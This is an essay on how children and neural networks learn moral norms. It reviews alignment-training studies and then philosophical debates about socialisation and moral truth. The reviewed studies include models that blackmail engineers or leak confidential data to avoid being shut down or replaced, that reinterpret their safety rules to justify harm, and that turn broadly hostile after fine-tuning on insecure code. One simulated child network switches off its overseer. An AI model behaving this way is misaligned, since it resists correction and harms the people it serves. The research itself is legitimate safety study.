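Some companies that develop language models write a specification, a document that describes how a model should behave. It can consist mostly of explicit rules, or it can explain the values behind them and leave more to the model's judgement. Li and colleagues compared three specifications that shared the same five core rules. The first stated the rules without explanation. The second expanded each rule into many sub-rules. The third explained the values and motivations behind each rule, and was as long as the second. For a hypothetical rule against pushing into queues, a sub-rule might be that being late is no excuse, while an explanation might be that the people in front have already waited.

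The researchers midtrained Qwen models on documents about one of the three specifications, then fine-tuned them on conversations in which an assistant followed it. In the test, which was quite unlike those conversations, the model managed a company's email, discovered that the company might replace it, and could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. Models trained on either of the longer specifications misbehaved less than those trained on the rules alone.

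Some of the models trained on bare rules had reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The researchers call this policy misuse, and it became less common with both additions:

| Model | Bare rules | Rules with sub-rules | Rules with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 6% | 2% | 0% |

A boy who knows only the rule "look after your sister" might lock her in her room and say he was keeping her safe. If he knows that the point is for her to be well and happy, he can't so easily use the rule as an excuse. Sub-rules can also block the excuse, but only if the person who wrote them thought of it. The results fit this explanation, though they concern only one kind of bad reasoning in two models. Since the sub-rules helped too, the experiment doesn't show that a specification needs reasons instead of rules.

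Li and colleagues also compared midtraining with a more direct way of teaching reasons, fine-tuning a model on good replies together with the reasoning that leads to them. They used another specification, about how a model should respond to the prospect of being shut down. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on the reasoning without midtraining reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively.

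The advantage shrank as the researchers increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 examples to 80,000. With the most data, both methods brought Qwen3-32B's misconduct close to zero, so the test could no longer show which worked better. Midtraining may therefore mainly reduce the number of examples needed. With a tenth as many examples, it did about as well on Qwen3-32B as fine-tuning on written-out reasoning.

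Rules that appear only in documents seem hard for models to learn. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on decisions that illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses; the other two appeared only in the midtraining documents. Midtraining raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples.

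In a second experiment, the team invented "Python 4", a version of the programming language Python with odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. Fine-tuning the models on some of the rules made them *less* likely to follow the others. Similarly, a child who practises only half the rules of a game may come to think the other half don't matter.

### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that Claude and other companies' models sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to stop this.

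Researchers first generated thousands of scenarios much like those in the test, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. This only reduced misconduct in three test dilemmas from 22% to 15%, although every transcript showed the right conduct in a very similar situation.

The researchers then generated the replies again with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it discussed its ethical reasons more often. In one of the new transcripts, it observed that changing some performance figures would amount to falsifying records. Training on the best of these sets reduced misconduct to about 3%.

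A third kind of training data was less like the test. A user described a dilemma of their own, in which breaking a norm would help them reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The amounts in the table are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes:

| Fine-tuning data | Amount | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in near-copies of the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
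| Good conduct with ethical reasoning in near-copies | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The model trained on the advice data also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. One would expect this if the near-copies taught the model how to behave in one type of situation and the advice taught it something more general. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. That comparison is weaker evidence because the two models also differ in other ways.

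These results come from a developer's tests of its own models. The researchers acknowledge that their tests cover a limited range of situations and that they don't fully understand why the methods work.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from reasons. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, training on the data reduced misconduct only to 19%. But the rewriting could have improved the advice itself or its tone as well as the reasons. A stricter experiment would keep the recommended conduct the same and compare good reasons with irrelevant ones of equal length. If the irrelevant reasons worked nearly as well, most of the benefit would have come from something else.

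Kutasov and colleagues also used midtraining on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later training by reward.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less success. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that made good choices, and another on the same number about AIs that made bad ones. The copies differed as expected on questions similar to the documents. But after further training in reasoning, mostly on problems with checkable answers, they behaved about equally well in more realistic tests. The copy trained on bad examples did better on one test of concern for human wellbeing.

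The OpenAI documents described fictional choices rather than a specification, and the researchers deliberately left out any later training in safe conduct. If midtraining works mainly by shaping what a model learns from later demonstrations, as in the cheese experiment, this omission would have limited its effect. The omission can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic reduced blackmail using documents followed by only a small amount of general conversation data. The content of the documents probably matters too.

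### When bad examples spread

Demonstrations can also teach a model more than anyone intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or otherwise unacceptable answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. For example, when asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model recommended that AI should enslave humanity.

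The researchers' earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), points out that the assistant in the training data did not tell users about the flaws. When the researchers added an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security, the misconduct did not spread. The code was just as insecure, but the reason changed what the model learned from it. Giving a teacher unsafe code for a class is helpful, whereas secretly giving it to a customer is a betrayal.

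Given thousands of examples of insecure code and none of bad advice, a learner that followed the size principle should have learned the rule "write insecure code" rather than the wider rule "harm people". The model's behaviour suggests that it already grouped different kinds of misconduct together, perhaps because people in its training texts who cheat in one way often cheat in others.

Alternatively, the model may have learned no new rule of this kind. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) treats the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. On this account, the insecure code weakened the model's habit of answering responsibly without teaching it to be malicious. Any such erosion must depend on what the examples contain, because training on secure code did not have this effect. According to Nature Asia, it is still unclear how the misconduct spreads from one task to another.

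Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its conduct in others. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own replies and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They gave an OpenAI model its ordinary training but included a small number of conversations designed to reward traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of conduct. When these conversations were all about health, the model also improved on tests of deception and cheating unrelated to health.

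They did this without midtraining documents, so a model can learn to behave better in new situations without first studying a specification. These are a developer's own results, however, and many of the 53 tests measure similar things. Counting the improved tests also doesn't measure how large the improvements were.

### Rewarding the language of a moral theory

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for how it reasons. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tried to teach a small Qwen model to follow one of three moral theories. A utilitarian aims to produce the most good, a deontologist asks what her duties are and which acts she must never do, and a virtue ethicist asks what kind of person she should be. The researchers used dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. For each theory, they trained a separate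 copy of the model on 119 dilemmas and tested it on 50 others.

A choice that fitted the theory earned 3 points, a choice that went against it lost 1, and an unclear answer lost 3. The model also got 0.3 points for each word from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points. So a wrong choice with seven of the right words still earned −1 + 2 = 1 point, though the right choice without any of them earned more. The reward did not depend on whether the words formed a sensible argument or had anything to do with the choice, even though models can easily produce moral language, as the small models with high-minded explanations showed.

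The model's score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964 on the new dilemmas, and its score for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue-ethics copy did not improve on its original 0.586. The deontological copy did best halfway through training and then got worse. The researchers reported its best score, which is probably somewhat too high because they used the test dilemmas to choose it.

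The researchers calculated the scores by putting the model's agreement with the three theories through a formula, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers. Depending on one of its settings, the formula can make a lead look larger. With that setting at 0.1, for example, a model that agreed with utilitarianism 90% of the time and with each of the other theories 50% of the time would score about 0.96 for utilitarianism.

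The experiment suggests that a model can learn from about a hundred cases to make choices closer to those a given theory recommends. But the answers counted as correct came from Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to reason according to each theory, so the small model may have learned how Claude applies utilitarianism, including any mistakes Claude makes.

### An agent that stores its reasons

In all these experiments, the model stored what it learned in its weights, where nobody can simply look it up. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that also learns from feedback but stores the result as explicit rules.

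The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. People sometimes stand on the bridge, where the agent could knock them into the river, and sometimes they fall in by themselves and will drown unless it rescues them. At first the agent ignores a drowning person. A "moral judge" then tells it that it had a reason to carry out a rescue, and the agent adds a rule to its list:

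- If somebody is in the water, rescue them.

In the same way, the agent can learn not to push people off the bridge. These are default rules, which hold unless a more important one overrides them. If the agent can reach a drowning person only by pushing someone else off the bridge, the two rules conflict, and it needs further feedback to learn which one has priority. Once the agent has determined its obligations, other parts of the system carry them out. For example, a trained network steers the agent to the person in the water, while a separate safeguard can block movements that would push someone in.

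This agent learns from examples and feedback, as children do according to step 1 of the argument, yet its mechanism contains rules. It could also adapt to a change like the father's new announcement about library books, because adding or reordering a rule changes every decision that depends on it. The charter-trained model, by contrast, needed new examples to change its behavior. People can also read the agent's rules to find out why it made a decision.

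However, the agent's designer has already given it the facts that matter, "there is somebody in the water" and "there is somebody on the bridge", just as Guarini gave his network the phrase "in self-defence". The judge in the experiments was a program that followed rules, so the agent was recovering rules that somebody had already written down. A human judge would be less consistent, and might give feedback that no short list of rules could fit. Dargasz also discusses how the framework leaves out consequences and their probabilities, which would matter if, say, a rescue were unlikely to succeed.

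### What internalisation could mean for a network

It is hard to say what it would mean for a network to follow a norm for its own sake. Researchers can at least test whether a network applies a norm or only recites it, and whether it still applies the norm when circumstances change.

A model can recite rules without applying them. After the 2% of contrary examples, the charter-trained model usually chose the cheapest crew, but in conversation it could still recite the charter and endorsed it about as often as the model that followed it. In another experiment by Baines and colleagues, a model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

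The team also varied the price difference between the charter's crew and the cheapest one. As the difference grew, the model shown no contrary examples kept following the charter, which is some evidence of internalisation, while the model shown such examples followed it less and less.

Kutasov and colleagues also worried that Claude might memorise the constitution without internalising it. They found that versions of the model that recalled the document better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less, and concluded that the model had "somewhat" internalised the content. But the versions had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve both recall and behaviour even if neither affected the other.

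The model also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". Similarly, a girl may know exactly what her family thinks about swearing and have a different view herself. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, which did very well on the tests of misconduct. It is unclear how reliable a language model's reports about itself are, so its conduct is probably better evidence.

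Internalised norms should also survive attempts to change them. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, and the one previously trained on beneficial traits worsened much less in other areas. But the other model had had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

#### A mother and child in a small world

Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI something like a mother's instinct to care for people. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) instead treats a network as the child and asks whether it still cares for others after its "mother" is gone.

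The child network acts in a simulated world where a few people sometimes ask for water. It has two steps to bring some, but it also earns a reward for a task of its own, which Balogh compares to a video game. If the water is poisoned, the child must replace it first. At first, a mother network judges each action the child proposes. If the action would harm someone, the mother carries out the right one instead, and the child earns no further reward from that attempt. The child learns to predict these judgements, and the mother is then removed.

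Balogh shows why a penalty for neglecting people would not be enough. If the reward for bringing water is 3 and the penalty for neglect is 10, the child will neglect a thirsty person whenever the reward for its own task exceeds 13. A large enough reward could also outweigh the boy's aversion to hitting, which had a value of −0.875. Balogh therefore gives the child a veto. The child predicts how acceptable each action is, rules out those below a threshold when a better one is available, and only then considers its own reward.

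With this veto, the child caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes without the mother, even after further learning had changed its internal activity. Balogh also proves that under certain conditions no reward, however large, can make the child choose a blocked action. These conditions demand a lot of the designer, who must define what counts as harm and describe every situation to the child in terms of 27 fixed roles, such as giving water to the person who asked for it. An earlier version, which learned people's names instead of roles, failed in a quarter to a third of cases involving a newcomer.

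So the child's care persists when nobody is watching, but largely because the designer protected it. In the cake example, this is like giving the boy a restraint that he can't remove. He leaves the cake alone wherever he goes, but we don't know whether he would keep the restraint if he had the choice. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto. In a version where the child could switch the mother off during its upbringing, it often did so if its own task was worth much more than the thanks it got for helping.

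### Why words work so well

The most effective lessons in these experiments usually combined demonstrations with explanations in words. A one-sentence reason can identify the feature that the examples have in common, which a learner may miss even after seeing many of them. A parent who says "now he's crying" similarly points out the relevant feature to a child.

This doesn't show that the models store reasons or rules as sentences. A model trained on an explanation still learns through small adjustments to its weights, and it can learn from a stated rule without storing it as a rule. So step 3 of the argument could be true even of a model that learned its norms from a long written constitution.

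The results offer less support for using language models as evidence that examples and feedback are enough. Jagadeesh and colleagues improved a model's conduct with reinforcement learning, without explanatory documents, but that model, like all the others, had already learned from an enormous amount of human text.

A model learns from a written explanation in the same way as from any other text, so one could call the explanation another example. But then everything a parent says to a child would also count as an example, and the claim that children learn morality mainly from examples could be true even if they learn it by being told rules.

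## Whether learning a community's norms is learning what is right

A child can learn well from examples, rules and reasons and still be misled, because her teachers may be wrong. Suppose a girl grows up in a society that practises slavery. Adults scold her for hitting her cousins or taking their things, but nobody objects when her uncle whips a man he owns. She learns quickly, applies the norms to new cases and follows them when she is alone. She also believes that it is acceptable to own people. A network trained on her community's verdicts would also classify slavery as acceptable.

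### Socialisation and moral knowledge

Paul Churchland saw that his account of moral learning invites this objection. Ward (2005), in *Defending Ethical Naturalism*, quotes him asking whether a child who learns to make moral distinctions is learning "genuine Moral Truths" or undergoing "mere socialization". On Churchland's account, the girl has formed prototypes of theft and cruelty from many examples, but none of her examples of cruelty involves an enslaved victim. The account explains her view of slavery as well as it explains that of a child whose parents oppose slavery, so it can't be used to determine which child is right.

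Ward mentions a related worry from Virginia Held, who thinks that people want recommendations from ethics, not explanations. He also mentions Hilary Putnam, who thinks that on an account of this kind we could call a moral judgement true only with a qualification such as "in the relevant social world".

Churchland partly agrees. He says a theory of the brain would no more be a theory of justice than a theory of how stars evolve, and moral and political thinkers still have to do their own work. But he thinks learners can gain moral knowledge, which he regards as a skill in finding one's way through social life, and people judge a skill by how well it works. Ward compares this with the view of the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that we learn from experience which methods of inquiry are better, as we do with methods of surgery or farming.

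Churchland can therefore say that some children have learned the wrong thing. He says that children who grow up in very deprived surroundings may learn quite well but acquire twisted prototypes, which are crudely useful where they live but fail in the wider society. The girl is a harder case for him because her wider society agrees with her.

### How a community could learn

Churchland answers that communities learn too. People find out what it is like to live under their norms, and over generations they change the prototypes they teach their children. Legislatures and courts outlive the people who work in them and record far more experience than anyone could gather in a lifetime. He thinks science improves in much the same way, through the same kind of learning in the brain.

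Churchland argues that science and law each have a fixed part and a changeable part. Engineers can't change the laws of nature but can build new things with them, and lawmakers can't change basic human nature but can design new institutions for it. This answers the possible objection that scientists study a world that stays the same whatever they believe, whereas laws change the society they govern.

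Two other philosophers doubt that this is progress. Alasdair MacIntyre thinks modern life has destroyed the close-knit communities in which people used to develop the virtues. Churchland compares regretting that loss to mourning the science that began with Aristotle, which for some 2,000 years joined medicine, astrology and alchemy in a common set of practices. Few people would want that science back, even though modern scientists in different fields may hardly understand one another. Churchland values the Enlightenment less for any moral theory than for institutions that help people compare ways of living and learn from mistakes.

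Owen Flanagan doubts that moral views progress much. He thinks they may just drift as economic and social conditions change. Churchland answers that he can find no difference between moral and scientific learning, in the brain or in institutions, that would allow progress in science but not in morality.

Ward defends Churchland with Flanagan's own definition of "mere" socialisation, which is socialisation that nobody views critically and that cannot be modified or refined. By this definition, a society with courts and competing points of view does more than merely socialise its children. But truth isn't part of the definition. The courts of a slaveholding society could spend two centuries refining the law on who owns an enslaved woman's child without ever considering whether anyone should own the child.

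### What counts as working, and for whom

Suppose the girl's society consists of ten slaveholders and five enslaved people. Slavery makes each slaveholder better off by 5 units of wellbeing and each enslaved person worse off by 20:

| Whose wellbeing counts | Total effect of slavery |
|---|---|
| Slaveholders only | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Everyone | (10 × 5) − (5 × 20) = −50 |

Slavery has a positive total in the first calculation and a negative total in the second. Slaveholders run the courts and the schools, so the feedback that shapes the next generation reflects the first. They may have all the facts right, but to get from the first calculation to the second they would have to make the moral judgement that enslaved people count. Counting everyone isn't enough either, because with 30 slaveholders the total would be 150 − 100 = 50, and slavery would still seem wrong.

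Scientists also disagree about what counts as success, but a badly designed bridge collapses no matter who is crossing it. Ward suggests that social arrangements face similar constraints. His example is the air pollution in Los Angeles between 1940 and 1960, which set off a struggle among businesses, private organisations and governments and changed how they dealt with one another. He also thinks that a group that refuses to respond to others will eventually fail. But everyone in a city breathes its smog, whereas slaveholders can make other people bear most of the harm of slavery. Slavery survived for thousands of years, and its collapse would not show that it was wrong, since decent societies collapse too.

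Churchland's comparison with science is more convincing if everyone affected can report how a practice works. Ward cites Margaret Walker, who says that a successful society needs public forums for evaluating moral judgements without suppressing relevant criticism from people with different viewpoints. On this view, a court that refused to hear enslaved people would be like a scientist who threw away half her measurements. This is a good answer to the objection that moral learning is only socialisation, but it makes a moral commitment, that everyone deserves a hearing, part of what it means for a practice to work.

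### Growing sensitivity to reasons

Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, states such commitments openly. He lists six features of a moral point of view that he thinks rival moral theories share. Such a point of view is impartial, general and consistent, doesn't depend on anyone's special authority, guides thought and action, and is concerned with harm and benefit to everyone affected. A learner makes moral progress by learning to respond to things that matter from this point of view, such as a person's pain. By this standard, the girl has learned her community's norms well but has a large gap in her moral understanding, because her uncle's whip hurts the man he owns as much as it would hurt her cousin.

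The uncle might reply that he does treat like cases alike, because he believes enslaved people feel less pain or can't look after themselves. These are factual claims, and he could find out that they are false. If he admitted the facts but said he didn't care, Railton's list would describe what his point of view lacked, but it wouldn't give him a reason he accepted.

Railton thinks learners can go beyond what their community shows them. He compares them with rats in a maze. While a rat rests, its brain replays routes it has taken and also begins to construct short cuts it has never tried. He suggests that children build similar models of people and actions, and that these models represent harm from other points of view as well as the child's own.

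His best example is children who become vegetarians in families that eat meat, some from about age six. They are more likely than children from vegetarian families to say they want to reduce animal suffering. Their family's approval can't easily explain their choice. They may have got the idea from a book or a friend, but they still had to find it more convincing than their family's daily example.

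The same ability to learn can spread prejudice, because children learn from an unrepresentative sample of the world. Railton notes that children from a stigmatised group often pick up the dominant culture's negative stereotypes of that group. He adds that shared activities with a common goal seem to reduce such bias best. Like May, he points to the recent change in attitudes to gay people, which he attributes partly to such contact.

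### Do intuitions respond to the right things?

Railton also defends some intuitions that psychologists have explained away. Cushman, for example, suggested that people object to pushing a man in front of a trolley because they have learned an aversion to pushing. Railton tested this idea informally by polling his ethics students on new cases:

- *Bus:* A suicide bomber is about to board a crowded bus. You can save five passengers by pushing a large man onto the bomber, which will kill them both. In a class of 42, 70% said you should.
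- *Beckon:* You can stop a trolley from killing five workers by beckoning to a large man, who will step onto the track and die. Usually 60% to 70% said you should not.
- *Wave:* You can wave five workers off the track, but another man will see you, step onto it and die. Some 70% to 90% said you should wave.

Most students accepted the push in Bus and rejected the gesture in Beckon, the opposite of what we would expect if they were judging from an aversion to pushing. In a later chapter on natural and artificial learning, Railton reports asking students how much they would trust a roommate who had acted in these ways. Most said they would trust the roommate less for pushing a man off a footbridge or beckoning him to his death. The most common answer for waving, or for switching a trolley to another track, was that their trust wouldn't change.

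Railton suggests that students draw on their experience of people and ask what kind of person would do such a thing. If so, their intuitions respond to something that matters, even if the students can't explain them. But these were classroom polls rather than controlled experiments, and students may say they would trust someone less for beckoning simply because they already think beckoning is wrong.

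In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) agrees with Railton that learned intuitions can be intelligent, but says that good ones require representative cases and a good trainer. For example, someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean and badly on a frozen lake in Manitoba. She also needs an instructor who knows which fish are worth catching. Greene thinks intuitions serve people fairly well within their own group but are less reliable in disputes between groups, because each group has trained its own members and that training may only have strengthened the disagreement.

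The girl had plenty of examples and consistent feedback, but a bad trainer. However, Greene defines a good trainer as one whose feedback fits the values of whoever ultimately evaluates the result, so if her uncle were the evaluator, he would consider her training excellent.

### Rational and still wrong

Shaun Nichols argues that people acquire some of their norms rationally, given the evidence they have. This doesn't make the norms correct. Suppose half the people around a girl are enslaved, and she hears adults condemn eight acts of cruelty, all against free people. If these acts were a random sample of what the rule forbids, the size principle would favour a rule protecting only free people over one protecting everyone by 2⁸ = 256 to 1.

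The child has reasoned well and reached a true conclusion about what her community forbids. But the adults' comments support a conclusion about right and wrong only if the adults are reliable judges of it. A belief can also be true without being rational, as when a man believes slavery is wrong only because a fortune-teller told him so.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes a similar point about Railton's work. It accepts that moral intuitions come from surprisingly sophisticated learning, but argues that philosophers need reasons to think a particular intuition is trustworthy before they rely on it.

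### When upbringing explains everything

The girl's upbringing may seem to discredit her acceptance of slavery. But the same argument threatens convictions that most people today share. Suppose a boy's parents have taught him that slavery is wrong:

1. His parents' approval and disapproval completely explain his conviction.
2. With the same upbringing, he would have the same conviction whether or not it was true.
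3. So the fact that he has it is no evidence that slavery is wrong.
4. If all moral convictions are like this, nobody's convictions are evidence of what is right.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It shows that the boy's conviction doesn't support the view that slavery is wrong, but it doesn't show that slavery is acceptable.

The first step is doubtful for people who depart from what those around them approve of, such as the young vegetarians. Even where approval explains a conviction, the second step may not follow. A pupil may believe that 7 × 8 = 56 only because her teacher praised that answer, but the teacher praised it because seven rows of eight make 56. The truth of the answer therefore helps explain her belief indirectly. Similarly, the boy's parents may oppose slavery because they have seen what it does to people.

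A defender of the argument can reply that the suffering explains the parents' conviction without the further claim that causing it was wrong. Some philosophers answer that the wrongness of the act consists in facts such as serious and unjustified harm, much as the heat of a gas consists in the motion of its molecules. An explanation that includes the harm would then also include the wrongness. But people have to rely on moral convictions to know that wrongness consists in such facts and to recognise which harms are unjustified, and the argument calls those convictions into question.

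Having to check moral convictions against other moral convictions may be less damaging than it sounds, because nobody can check their eyesight without using some of their senses. Railton points out that infants have to trust their senses and memory before they have evidence that either is reliable, and only later learn when to doubt them. People could likewise trust their moral convictions at first and learn when to doubt them. The comparison is imperfect because a child who misjudges a step soon falls, while a slaveholder may never suffer for his mistake.

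The debunking argument is more useful against some convictions than others. Slaveholders profit from teaching children to accept slavery, so they have a motive to teach it whether or not it is wrong. That is a good reason to distrust what they teach, but it doesn't apply to everyone who teaches children that slavery is wrong.

### A crowd as the trainer

Delphi, which learned from crowdworkers' judgements, raises the same problem. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat and colleagues object that a view is not right just because most crowdworkers hold it. A system that learns their opinions and then labels an act "wrong" presents what some people believe as a moral verdict.

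Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States and is not a moral authority, but users who read "it's wrong" may still take it as a verdict. They base their approach on John Rawls, who proposed looking for moral principles that fit people's judgements about particular cases. But Rawls had in mind the careful judgements of well-informed and impartial people, and a crowdworker labelling one short description after another may be neither. Jiang and colleagues accept that learning from such judgements is not enough, so they built the second version of Delphi, which adds stated principles.

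Delphi's high score can't show whether learning a community's norms is learning what is right, because the test counted every disagreement with the crowdworkers as an error. If the crowdworkers' judgment of a case was prejudiced and Delphi's was not, Delphi's answer was still marked wrong. An abolitionist who took such a test in the girl's society would be marked wrong on every question about slavery.

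Asking more people helps only with mistakes they don't all share. If five people each judge a case correctly with a probability of 80%, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if all five grew up with the same prejudice, they will make the same mistake, and asking more people with that prejudice won't correct it.

Communities also disagree with one another. Suppose 80% of the labels come from people who think one may refuse food to a neighbour who asks, and 20% from people who think this is wrong, as the BaYaka might. If the training data don't show which community each label came from, the network will match the most labels by always giving the majority's answer. Its accuracy will be 80% overall, 100% for the larger community and 0% for the smaller one. If the trainer adds the name of the community to each case, the network can learn to predict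 both communities' answers. But when members of the two communities eat together, somebody still has to decide which norm applies.

In his 2020 chapter, Railton suggests that machines should learn to recognise benefits and harms through long experience of working with others, rather than being programmed with principles or designed to match the values of the people they meet. He would also want them to have enough independence to question a harmful goal, as small children sometimes question a harmful rule. This might help a machine in the girl's society to notice the man her uncle whips. It would also make the machine harder to supervise, because when it rejected people's verdicts, they would need to work out whether it had noticed something they had missed or had gone wrong.

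### What would count as success

If a network's moral judgements matched those of the girl's community perfectly, whether it had learned what is right would depend partly on what moral judgements are. A *relativist* thinks they are true or false only relative to some standard, usually a community's. A *realist* thinks some moral judgements are true whatever any person or community believes. An *expressivist* thinks moral judgements mainly express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describe facts.

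A relativist could say that the network's acceptance of slavery is correct by the community's standards. But matching the community's verdicts might not be enough, because those verdicts can conflict with its own deeper standards. If its members say that nobody should suffer for an accident of birth, a relativist can use that principle to criticize their practice of enslaving the children of enslaved people. The relativist also has to say whether the enslaved people belong to the community and, if they do, why the slaveholders' standards should prevail.

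A realist would say that the network was wrong about slavery, however well it predicted its trainers' verdicts. On this view, the verdicts are at best evidence of what is right, and how good that evidence is depends on who gave them and what they knew. Realists therefore need a way to find moral errors other than comparing the network with its trainers, and they disagree about what that could be.

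Expressivists think a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a moral fact that the network could get right or wrong. They can still condemn slavery in a society where everyone accepts it, because they disapprove of slavery wherever it occurs. They would call a network's judgement correct only if they shared the attitude it expressed. If the network had no attitudes, its output "it's wrong" might predict disapproval very accurately without expressing any.
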